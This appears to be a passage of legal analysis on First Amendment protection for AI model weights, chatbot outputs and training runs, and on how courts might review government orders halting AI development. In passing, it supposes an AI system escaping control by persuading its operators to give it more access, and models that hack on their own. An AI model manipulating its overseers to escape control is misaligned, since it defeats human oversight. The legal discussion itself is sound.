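In *Corley*, the Second Circuit extended First Amendment coverage to object code, provided that it conveys information to people. Rozenshtein therefore goes too far when he writes that courts have avoided treating object code, which few programmers read, as protected expression. A file does not fall outside the First Amendment just because it is hard to read. But weights have no readable original, whereas object code usually starts as source code that somebody wrote.

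The lawyer Michel Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have usually let governments restrict instructions under intermediate scrutiny. Paradis argues that a language model's weights are "pure speech" because they encode a vast body of writing, and that a law aimed at them should therefore face strict scrutiny, which is much harder to satisfy.

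Paradis answers the objection about readability by pointing out that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in storage. Nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable. Instrumental music has no literal meaning, but the First Amendment fully covers it.

He also stresses that developers choose the training text and how much weight to give each part, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court's majority treated selecting and presenting other people's speech as expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it.

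The comparison with a CD-ROM isn't convincing, because no software turns weights back into the library they came from, except for passages the model has memorised. The argument about curation is better, but the platforms in *Moody* showed their compilations to users, while someone who downloads a weights file can't see what the developer selected. A judge could agree that choosing the data was expressive and still ask what the file expresses to the person who receives it.

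In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reverse Paradis's ranking. They think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, discuss and refine them in a language people can read. They think it probably does not cover the weights, because people don't debate a trillion parameters individually. They compare a model to a skyscraper, which has both expressive architecture and purely functional elevator shafts, but they accept that a language model's function is much harder to separate from expression.

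These writers disagree partly because Paradis asks what a model's weights represent, while Mark and Scher ask whether people use them to communicate with each other. The older cases favour Mark and Scher, because the judges in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* all relied on the fact that programmers can share ideas through code.

Mark and Scher overread *Bernstein* when they write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, since the panel expressed no opinion on it. They also suggest that a company's algorithms may have a weaker claim than an academic's. That is doubtful, because books and newspapers don't lose First Amendment coverage when their publishers sell them for profit.

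Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree that weights are predominantly functional and conclude that sharing them is conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that thieves may target. That point adds little to the legal argument, because a thief might also target an unpublished novel, which is speech.

### Applying the Third Circuit's test

In *Defense Distributed*, the Third Circuit told judges to consider five factors when deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code. Suppose a company posts the weights of a large language model for anyone to download, along with a short program for running it and a technical report.

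The technical nature of the file counts against the company, because weights are neither source code nor object code. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, note that models are not code at all. The company might then not be bound by the code cases, but it would also lose the benefit of them.

The way people use the weights also mostly counts against treating them as speech, since the typical downloader runs the model to write software or answer customers. The company could reply that a language model's main function is to produce text, whereas a printable-gun file produces a gun. That distinction is fair, but it makes protection for the weights depend on whether the First Amendment covers the outputs.

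The company has a mixed case that its release is communication between people. People download the weights, but only their computers process the numbers. The technical report and the short program are plainly communications between people, so an order against publishing them would raise a First Amendment problem whether or not the weights are speech.

The company might say its purpose is to support open research. Rozenshtein accepts that someone could also distribute weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

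The last consideration, what the file communicates, is the hardest for the company. Paradis would answer, roughly, "a representation of the world," but the Third Circuit dismissed the gun-file complaint because it described the files' value in similarly abstract terms. The company would need to identify people who learned something from the weights and explain what they learned.

Interpretability researchers could supply that evidence. They study a model's internal workings, for example by recording which internal values change when it handles a particular concept, then altering those values to see whether its answers change. *Position* (2025), a paper on access to AI models, proposes requiring laboratories to publish small versions of their leading models so more outsiders can do this research. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, independent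 researchers could study a system close to the best then available.

These researchers learn things from weights that they could not learn by chatting with the model. A researcher could argue that weights therefore convey information to a person, as *Corley* requires, at least after enough analysis. The government would reply that a biologist learns from a tissue sample, which nobody considers speech. It would also quote an article by Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who wrote that leading experts needed months to begin understanding one medium-sized model.

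A small research model would be the best test case for whether weights are speech. If a scientist trains a tiny network to show how such systems learn addition, and publishes the weights with her paper, she is giving colleagues the evidence for her claim. Corley published DeCSS with his article for much the same reason. The scientist's network has no practical use, so it is hard to call its weights functional.

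A company releasing a trillion-parameter model can't rely on all of her argument just because some of the people who download it are scientists. The Third Circuit did not say whether a few expert readers are enough. The company would have a better chance in Ohio, where *Junger* applies, because the Sixth Circuit found that source code could convey ideas. But it would have to persuade the court to extend that ruling from source code to weights.

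Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not justify banning the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech, because the ban would stop people from playing. He thinks a similar argument rarely protects model weights, since most people use hosted models and don't need the weights themselves. That reasoning fails if a halt order also shuts down the hosted service, or if someone relies on a model that they can only run from downloaded weights.

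### Who speaks when a chatbot answers?

An AI model has no constitutional rights of its own. Lawyers sometimes cite a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk and objected to paying for a business licence. The federal appeals court in Atlanta refused to consider whether the city had infringed Blackie's own free speech, and joked that he could "clearly speak for himself". If a history teacher in Ohio asks a hosted model to explain the arguments for and against tariffs, the First Amendment can cover the answer only through the developer's rights or the teacher's rights as a user or reader.

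Developers do not write a chatbot's answers, but they shape them by choosing training data, rewarding some kinds of answer over others and deciding what the model should refuse to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that a chatbot's outputs can reflect its creators' expressive choices.

Salib, a law professor, replies that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text. Atkinson and colleagues develop this argument more fully, saying that speech requires a person who intends to convey something, which is why a black armband worn in protest is speech and a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not. Developers of general-purpose models don't intend any particular answer, and often avoid training for one because a flexible model is more useful. They also disclaim the results, as Google does when it tells users that Gemini's suggestions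 don't represent its views.

*Speech Certainty* (Austin and Levy, 2025) argues for a different requirement: words are someone's speech only if the speaker "knows what he said when he said it". A programmer who writes fixed rules can know what a program will produce, but a company that uses machine learning can't, because the system works out its own rules and always makes some errors. The paper is mainly about the systems that social media companies use to rank, recommend and remove posts, but its principle would also exclude a chatbot's answers.

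Case law doesn't support either requirement in its strictest form. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished booksellers even if they did not know what was in an obscene book. The justices reasoned that under such a law, sellers would stock only books they had read. The First Amendment therefore protected someone who distributed words he might not have known. Austin and Levy could answer that each book had an author who knew what it said.

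The Court has also held that a speaker doesn't need a specific message to receive First Amendment protection. In *Hurley*, a 1995 case about a Boston parade, it wrote that the Amendment unquestionably covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. This weakens the argument that a developer must intend a particular message, but it does not show that a developer can claim as its own speech a sentence its model wrote about tariffs, which nobody at the company chose or has seen.

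Justice Barrett raised the same problem in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts qualify. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a critical account of a trial court ruling in San Jose, shows that judges are still dividing platforms' decisions into different types. Its headline indicates that the court treated blocking content, but not recommending it, as protected.

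A developer's speech claim is strongest for rules that its staff deliberately chose. If officials ordered a company to drop its rule against writing racist jokes, the company could fairly compare itself to the platforms in *Moody*. Its claim to each answer the model gives is much weaker. The claim to answers would be stronger for a specialised model, such as one that a church trains on its own sermons to explain its doctrine. Atkinson and colleagues accept that outputs are more likely to be protected when a developer directs the model towards a distinct result.

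The teacher could also claim the text as her own speech if she had asked for a leaflet opposing the tariffs, corrected the draft and handed it out. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect such text as an amplified form of human speech. They acknowledge that a user controls far less than a painter, who controls each stroke, but they doubt that an unpredictable tool would make the user's speech unprotected. Atkinson and colleagues disagree because they consider the link between a prompt and its result too weak.

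Mark and Scher have the better argument about text that a person adopts and publishes. The leaflet would be her speech even if she had copied half of it from a dead author. But a halt order wouldn't stop her from distributing the leaflet. It would take away a tool for writing it, but she could still write one herself. Her claim is even weaker if she only wanted to read about tariffs.

### The right to receive information

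Courts have recognised a right to receive information as well as a right to speak, which matters for someone who only wants to read. Congress once required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down that law because it burdened the American addressee's First Amendment rights. The Court did not need to decide whether the foreign sender had any such rights.

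Several free speech advocates apply this reasoning to AI. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative is letting the government decide what answers a model may give. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that courts should focus on users' right to receive a chatbot's words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that without First Amendment protection for outputs, the government might ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

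Atkinson and colleagues answer that a right to receive speech exists only if there is speech to receive. A smoke detector gives people useful information that is not speech, and a city that removes a rock does not violate the First Amendment rights of a visitor who finds deep meaning in its shape. On their view, users generally have a weak right to receive a model's outputs or none at all.

*Lamont* doesn't settle this dispute. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who observes that the Supreme Court has extended First Amendment protection to the words of foreign propagandists and dead people for the benefit of listeners. These cases establish that a reader can have rights when the speaker has none. But all of those words had human authors, so the cases don't establish that there can be speech without a speaker.

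But the comparison with a rock is poor. The teacher reads the answer for the same reasons she would read an encyclopedia, and a government that wanted to control what people think about tariffs would have as much reason to censor one as the other. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said this danger comes closest to the core of what the First Amendment protects against. She also rejected the view that everything an AI company does is speech.

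Courts will probably protect at least some outputs on the basis of readers' rights, especially if officials object to the opinions in them. A judge would find it hard to accept that Congress could ban every chatbot from criticising tariffs without any reader being able to challenge the ban. It is less clear that readers could challenge an order to shut down a model because of its hacking ability.

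Readers' rights would help little if an IEEPA order cut off only foreign users. In a 2020 case about foreign aid groups, the Supreme Court wrote that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. The designer in Toronto therefore couldn't claim a First Amendment right to read the model's history of posters. The company would have to rely on its own right to speak to her. The Ninth Circuit recognised a right to address foreign audiences in *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), which concerned the export of documentaries. But the company's claim to be the speaker is weaker than readers' claim to receive the model's output. American users would have their own claim only if they lost access too, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

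### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court first faced these arguments in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character Technologies and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had led him to it and that Google had helped develop the service.

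The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words, and compared the chatbots to characters in video games and people on social media. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company also quoted Justice Scalia, who wrote in 2010 that the First Amendment refers to "speech" and not to speakers. Garcia's lawyers cited the case of Blackie the cat in response.

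Judge Conway rejected the company's argument at that stage on 21 May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had to show how chatbots were similar to other protected media, not just that they were similar.

The judge left open whether the output of large language models is speech, though Courthouse News reported that she had decided large language models are not speech. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University notes that she added the words "at this stage". She also allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, including a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". That is hard to reconcile with her doubt that there was any speech, unless she meant only that the company could make the argument and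 might win it later with more evidence.

Her ruling drew objections from free speech groups. AEI and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), doubted her use of Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. Their criticism has some force, because Barrett was asking whether a platform expresses itself when an AI tool removes posts, and she did not discuss whether people have a right to read what an AI writes. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an immediate appeal. By contrast, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that the outputs lacked human intent and that the court should gather facts before deciding.

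The case ended before Judge Conway or an appeals court could resolve the question. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other judges may cite the May 2025 order, but they don't have to follow it.

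A later dispute reached an appeals court, though that court gave no explanation. Minnesota passed a law that bars companies from letting users create realistic images showing an identifiable person's intimate body parts that were not in the original photo. Elon Musk's company xAI, which offers an image generator, sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect in August 2026, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

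On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have found the law too broad without accepting that every AI image is speech. A suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University may provide another test. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence.

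### Is training more like filming or like building a machine?

If the government stopped a training run, the developer would argue that the right to publish means little when officials can prevent the work that publishing depends on. Courts have often accepted this argument. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. In *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2017), the Third Circuit held that people have a right to film the police in public, because protecting a video would achieve little without protecting the act of making it.

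The developer could add that the Supreme Court described the "creation" of information as speech in *Sorrell*, the 2011 case about doctors' prescription records. But the Third Circuit has declined to read that statement literally.

The filming cases help only if training produces speech, and it does so less directly than filming. A camera records the footage that people will watch, while training produces a file that nobody reads but that later helps to produce text on request. That is more like building a printing press than filming a protest. A ban on building presses would surely violate the First Amendment, since presses do little except print. But a large model also writes malware, runs other software and controls machines, so the government could have many reasons to stop its training that are unrelated to publishing.

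*Corley* is a more direct obstacle. The Second Circuit said in that case that commands to a computer are never protected speech, and a training run consists of a very large number of such commands. A developer can publish its training program as source code and claim coverage for the publication, but running the program on thousands of chips is a separate act.

The government would also cite *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's refusal to let a man use his passport to visit Cuba and learn about conditions there. The Court reasoned that almost any restriction on action could be described as reducing the flow of information, and that the right to speak does not include an unlimited right to gather information. An AI company could similarly argue that a limit on electricity or chips reduces the flow of information, but it would probably lose.

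The developer has a better argument from the ink tax case if the government singles out a few companies. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper that each publication used in a year, so only a handful of large newspapers paid. The Court objected both to the special tax on the press and to its falling on so few papers. An order that applied only to training runs above a very high computing threshold would also affect only a few companies.

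But the Court knew that newspapers were speakers, and a developer would still have to prove that its training is part of speaking. Under *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, the 1986 bookstore case, the First Amendment applies if expressive conduct prompted the penalty or if the law singles out people engaged in expression. A computing threshold that applied equally to language models, protein models and weather models would meet neither condition. An order naming only language models would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

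An article on the law and national security website Lawfare argues that a bill preventing the creation and distribution of models with hazardous capabilities would survive a First Amendment challenge, partly because weights are much less expressive than source code. That argument probably holds for an order to stop a large training run because of what the model might be able to do.

Rules about the content of training data are different because choosing which texts to include resembles editing an anthology. Paradis has good reason to compare it to other protected editorial decisions. He notes that China's government reviews training data to control what models say about politics. An American order to remove criticism of the president from a training set would be an attempt to suppress ideas, and the developer could challenge it without proving that the weights are speech.

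The same reasoning could protect the church that trains a model on its sermons. If officials banned the training because they disliked the doctrine, the church could argue that they had stopped it from preparing a religious message, much as if they had seized the paper for its pamphlets. A company training a general-purpose model couldn't make that argument against an order that let it choose any texts but limited how much computing power it could use for training.

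## If the First Amendment applies, could a halt order still stand?

Even if a judge accepts that publishing a model's weights, or using the model to answer users, is speech, the government can still win. The judge would ask why officials issued the halt order, because their reason largely determines how strong their justification must be.

If the government restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. If the restriction doesn't depend on the topic or message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. They uphold the restriction if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). If the government regulates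 conduct that expresses nothing, it may not have to satisfy any First Amendment test, even when the person it stops is a publisher.

A city's ban on posters criticising the mayor faces strict scrutiny, while a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. faces intermediate scrutiny. If fire inspectors close a theatre because its wiring is dangerous, the owner probably has no First Amendment claim. A rule that mentions no topic still counts as content-based, and so faces strict scrutiny, if the government adopted it because it disliked what people were saying or can justify it only by referring to what they say.

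### A burned draft card and a closed bookstore

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. A jury convicted him under a federal law against destroying draft cards, and in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The justices assumed that burning the card was partly expressive. But the government wanted the cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, which had nothing to do with O'Brien's message. A rule of this kind is valid if:

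- the government has the constitutional power to make it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- it restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

According to Paradis, appeals courts have applied this test to people who distribute instructions for evading taxes, making drugs or committing murder for hire. He adds that laws restricting speech for national security reasons have sometimes survived even the strict scrutiny he favours for language models.

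*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is even more favourable to the government. Officials sought to close an adult bookstore's building for a year under a public health law after an investigator found prostitution there. The Supreme Court didn't apply the *O'Brien* test because prostitution, unlike burning a draft card in protest, expresses nothing. The owners also remained free to sell the same books elsewhere.

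*Arcara* has two limits. The First Amendment still applies if a rule about ordinary conduct falls disproportionately on people engaged in expression, as the tax on newspapers' ink did. And Justice O'Connor wrote separately that the case would have been different if officials had used the prostitution as a pretext for closing a store whose books they disliked.

### Loss of control and hacking

Suppose the president forbids all training runs above a computing threshold, whatever the type of model, because officials fear that people would lose control of the resulting systems. Government lawyers would compare the training run to the prostitution in *Arcara*, arguing that each is conduct by a business that also deals in speech.

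The comparison is imperfect because the bookseller could move to another street, but a developer under a national ban has nowhere in the country to train its next model. A judge might therefore apply *O'Brien* to be safe. The government would still have a strong case, because keeping control of powerful machines is an important interest unrelated to anyone's message. The developer would have to challenge the threshold, for instance by showing that it stopped many harmless projects.

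Officials could weaken this case by explaining the danger badly. If they said the system might escape control by persuading its operators to give it more access, the harm they described would depend on people believing what they read, and the halt would look much more like a restriction on a message.

An order about cyberattacks is harder to classify, because a model can break into a computer itself or explain to a user how to do it. When an AI agent does the hacking, the government can rely on *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny because of what the DVD program did. The same reasoning would cover publishing the weights of a model that can hack on its own. When a model explains a software flaw to a user, the danger comes from the information, so strict scrutiny is more likely.

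Mark and Scher acknowledge that this line is hard to draw, since nearly everything a language model produces is text that a person reads or other software turns into action. They think that rules against instructions for biological weapons will probably need content-based filters, and that such instructions are speech. But they also call preventing a model from writing such instructions "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech". A developer would quote the first view, and the government would quote the second. The first is more convincing when a person has to read the answer and act on it.

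An order that stopped a model entirely because of its hacking skill would also stop it from explaining tariffs or writing poems. That makes the order look less like censorship of a particular subject, but the government would have to justify burdening a larger amount of harmless speech.

### What the Supreme Court decided about TikTok

TikTok and some of its users argued that the 2024 statute requiring ByteDance to give up control of the app violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing argument.

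The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The statute regulated who could control a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But a ban on an app with 170 million American users would plainly burden what those users said and watched. The Court noted that it had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a rule about non-expressive activity burdens speakers enough to trigger First Amendment review. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment applied, because TikTok expresses itself by compiling and curating videos.

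The Court then chose intermediate scrutiny because Congress hadn't singled out any topic or opinion, and TikTok could not escape the ban by changing the videos it showed. The government's main reason, keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data, was also unrelated to the videos' content. Congress had named one company, which often raises suspicion, but the justices thought TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently.

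TikTok argued that China was unlikely to obtain the data in this way because it had better methods. The Court answered that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" and that the government did not have to wait for the harm to occur. Congress also did not have to choose the mildest measure available. The justices thought it mattered that the ban was conditional and would end if ByteDance sold the app.

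The government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on TikTok, which is much closer to a concern about content. A similar goal had helped defeat the IEEPA order against the app in 2020. It made no difference in 2025 because the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the statute for the data reason alone. If the government had one good reason and one dubious reason for halting an AI model, the order could therefore survive a First Amendment challenge if the government showed that it would have issued it for the good reason alone.

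Justice Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral, but voted to uphold it whichever test applied. The D.C. Circuit had earlier upheld it while assuming strict scrutiny applied. Even under strict scrutiny, a speaker can lose when the government has a detailed record about national security.

A president who halted an American AI developer could not rely on all of this reasoning. The Court emphasised "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and wrote that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. TikTok's special characteristic was that a foreign adversary controlled it, which would not be true of an American developer. Congress had also passed the TikTok law by votes of 352 to 65 and 79 to 18, after officials spent years negotiating with the company. An emergency order written in a few days would have no comparable record. The government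 might want to fill that gap with secret tests of the model, but in TikTok's case the justices relied only on public evidence, and Gorsuch objected to using evidence the company could not see.

The ruling also suggests a dilemma for anyone drafting a halt order. A ban that ends once the model reliably refuses to help with hacking would burden less speech than a permanent one. But the developer could escape that ban by changing the model's output, an option TikTok did not have, so the ban would look more like a rule about content. Officials could reduce this problem by basing the conditions on what the model can do as an agent or how well the company guards the weights.

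### Expert help for terrorist groups

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows how far the government can go even when it restricts speech because of its content. A federal law forbids giving "material support", including training, expert advice and services, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. Some American lawyers and humanitarian organisations wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, how to use international law and resolve conflicts peacefully.

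The government said it was regulating conduct and asked for intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court disagreed, because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they told the groups. The Court applied a more demanding test but still upheld the ban. The justices accepted that peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence, and that a group could use negotiations to gain time before attacking again.

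Mark and Scher see this as the best precedent for restricting the release of dangerous models. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, so a court might also accept evidence about harms a model could cause later. They think judges would find the spread of biological weapons an easier comparison than loss of control, which may seem too abstract.

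Their comparison is useful but overstated. The material support law applied to help given to particular groups under those groups' direction or in coordination with them. The Court stressed that Americans could still speak and write independently about the same groups. A ban on helping a named hacking group use a model would fit that reasoning well. A company that posts weights for everyone is much closer to an independent publisher, even though the hackers can download them too.

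The Court also had evidence from Congress, which had made findings about terrorist groups, and from an executive official, whose sworn declaration explained why even peaceful support was dangerous. The justices gave the government's judgment considerable respect, but wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

### Orders that stop publication in advance

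A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Judges have been especially suspicious of prior restraints since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when the Supreme Court called preventing them the chief purpose of press freedom.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher overstate the authority of those words by treating them as the Court's own test. They come from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined, though lawyers often use them as the standard.

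In 1979, the government persuaded one trial judge to block *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including the right to free speech. A newspaper then published similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Mark and Scher distinguish between two ways of restricting AI in advance. One is a research classification scheme, under which officials would declare certain methods secret, as they do with nuclear weapons designs. If the government then stopped a researcher from publishing, it would be imposing a classic prior restraint and would have to meet something like Stewart's standard. In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet it, because the government had no evidence about AI comparable to what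 it knew about the bomb. A judge would consider the evidence available when the government brought the case.

They see a requirement to obtain approval before releasing weights or offering hosted access as an administrative prior restraint, similar to a film licensing board. Courts accept these schemes more readily, but usually require four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
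- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

An IEEPA order that banned releases except under licence would have trouble meeting those requirements. The Act sets no criteria or deadline for granting a licence, and in practice the applicant has to persuade the agency. The limits on judicial review of export decisions would further weaken a Commerce Department licensing rule. An order with no licensing process would be even harder to defend. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint.

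The government could avoid this problem by showing that its licensing rule does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in city parks. Because the rule applied to picnics and political rallies alike, the city needed adequate standards but not all the safeguards required of a film censor. An AI licence would resemble the park permit if it were based on computing power, but it would be closer to film censorship if officials had to read a model's answers to decide whether to grant it.

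Nobody can take back weights once they are published, and the Fifth Circuit had the same concern about the printable-gun files. That makes a short pause easier to defend and helps the government show that the damage would be irreparable. It helps less in showing that the damage would be direct and immediate, because somebody would still have to download the model, get it to attack a target and succeed.

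This doctrine doesn't fit a training run well, because a developer that has just started training has nothing to publish yet, whereas the newspapers already had the Pentagon Papers and were ready to print them. Even a judge who considered training to be speech would probably look at the order's purpose and apply *O'Brien*, unless officials had stopped the run to prevent a particular publication.

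### The International Criminal Court sanctions

Judges have blocked IEEPA orders on First Amendment grounds. The 2025 order behind the sanctions on Francesca Albanese also barred Americans from providing services to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, had been helping the prosecutor's office with evidence and legal analysis. They stopped because they could now go to prison for helping, and they sued in Maine.

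The government argued that the order burdened speech only incidentally. Garvan, Hogle, Heiden and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Their Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, answered that the advocates provided their services entirely by speaking and writing, as the teachers in *Humanitarian Law Project* had. They cited a New York judge's 2021 ruling on a similar order. The judge found that order content-based because it restricted only speech that benefited the prosecutor, and did not think the government's national security reasons justified it.

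The advocates' lawyers also argued that the order was far too broad. The government wanted to discourage the court from prosecuting citizens of the United States and its allies, but the ban also covered help with investigations that the United States supported, such as the one into crimes in Ukraine. The lawyers argued that the ban would fail even intermediate scrutiny because much of the restricted speech had no apparent connection to that goal.

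The judge in Maine granted the injunction in July 2025, finding that the order appeared to restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The judges in *Rona v. Trump* and the Albanese case also ruled against the government.

These cases matter for AI because OFAC treats hosted software as a service. The First Amendment may still protect a service if it consists of speech and is illegal because of its message. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to an IEEPA ban on services that kept an Oregon community group from campaigning alongside a sanctioned charity. It ruled for the group even though the government had linked the charity to terrorism.

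An AI company would be in a similar position if sanctions stopped its researchers from sending a safety analysis to colleagues abroad. Its claim would be weaker if it were selling a foreign ministry access to a model, because the company has no particular message for the ministry and the ban would apply regardless of the model's output. Smith and Radhakrishnan also challenged the order only as it applied to their own speech. A developer that won the same kind of relief might be free to publish its research while the government still blocked its chips and payments.

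### Retaliation against a single developer

An order that is lawful when it applies to every large developer may be unlawful if officials use it to punish one of them for criticising the government. The developer can base this claim on its executives' public statements, so it does not have to prove that weights, outputs or training are speech.

Anthropic won such a case in August 2026. It had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February 2026.

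The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few days later. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

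The officials' words made that difficult. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memorandum justifying the designation included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted the same restrictions on Claude for two years without calling them a security risk. It also kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic that a deal was very close.

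The government asked for deference on national security. Its lawyers told the court that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). A future president could use that argument to halt almost any model. Lin answered that all advanced models are opaque, so opacity could not explain why officials had punished only Anthropic. She also found that the government no longer defended its main technical claim, that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

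Lin distinguished an earlier 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about federal employees' unions. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared in talking points accompanying the order, and the order itself had a legitimate national security basis. A few hostile remarks will therefore not defeat a halt order if officials can show a real danger and would have acted without the hostility.

Lin also found a Fifth Amendment violation, because the government had not told Anthropic its reasons or given it a chance to answer them before imposing the ban. Officials can act before taking those steps in an emergency, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before the group can move it. In her view, the government had shown no such urgency here. She permanently blocked the measures but left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She did not decide whether the government had also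 discriminated against the company's viewpoint.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached a different result on a related designation that the department had made under a 2018 supply chain law. The judges held 2–1 that officials had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term they considered essential, not because it supported more AI regulation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

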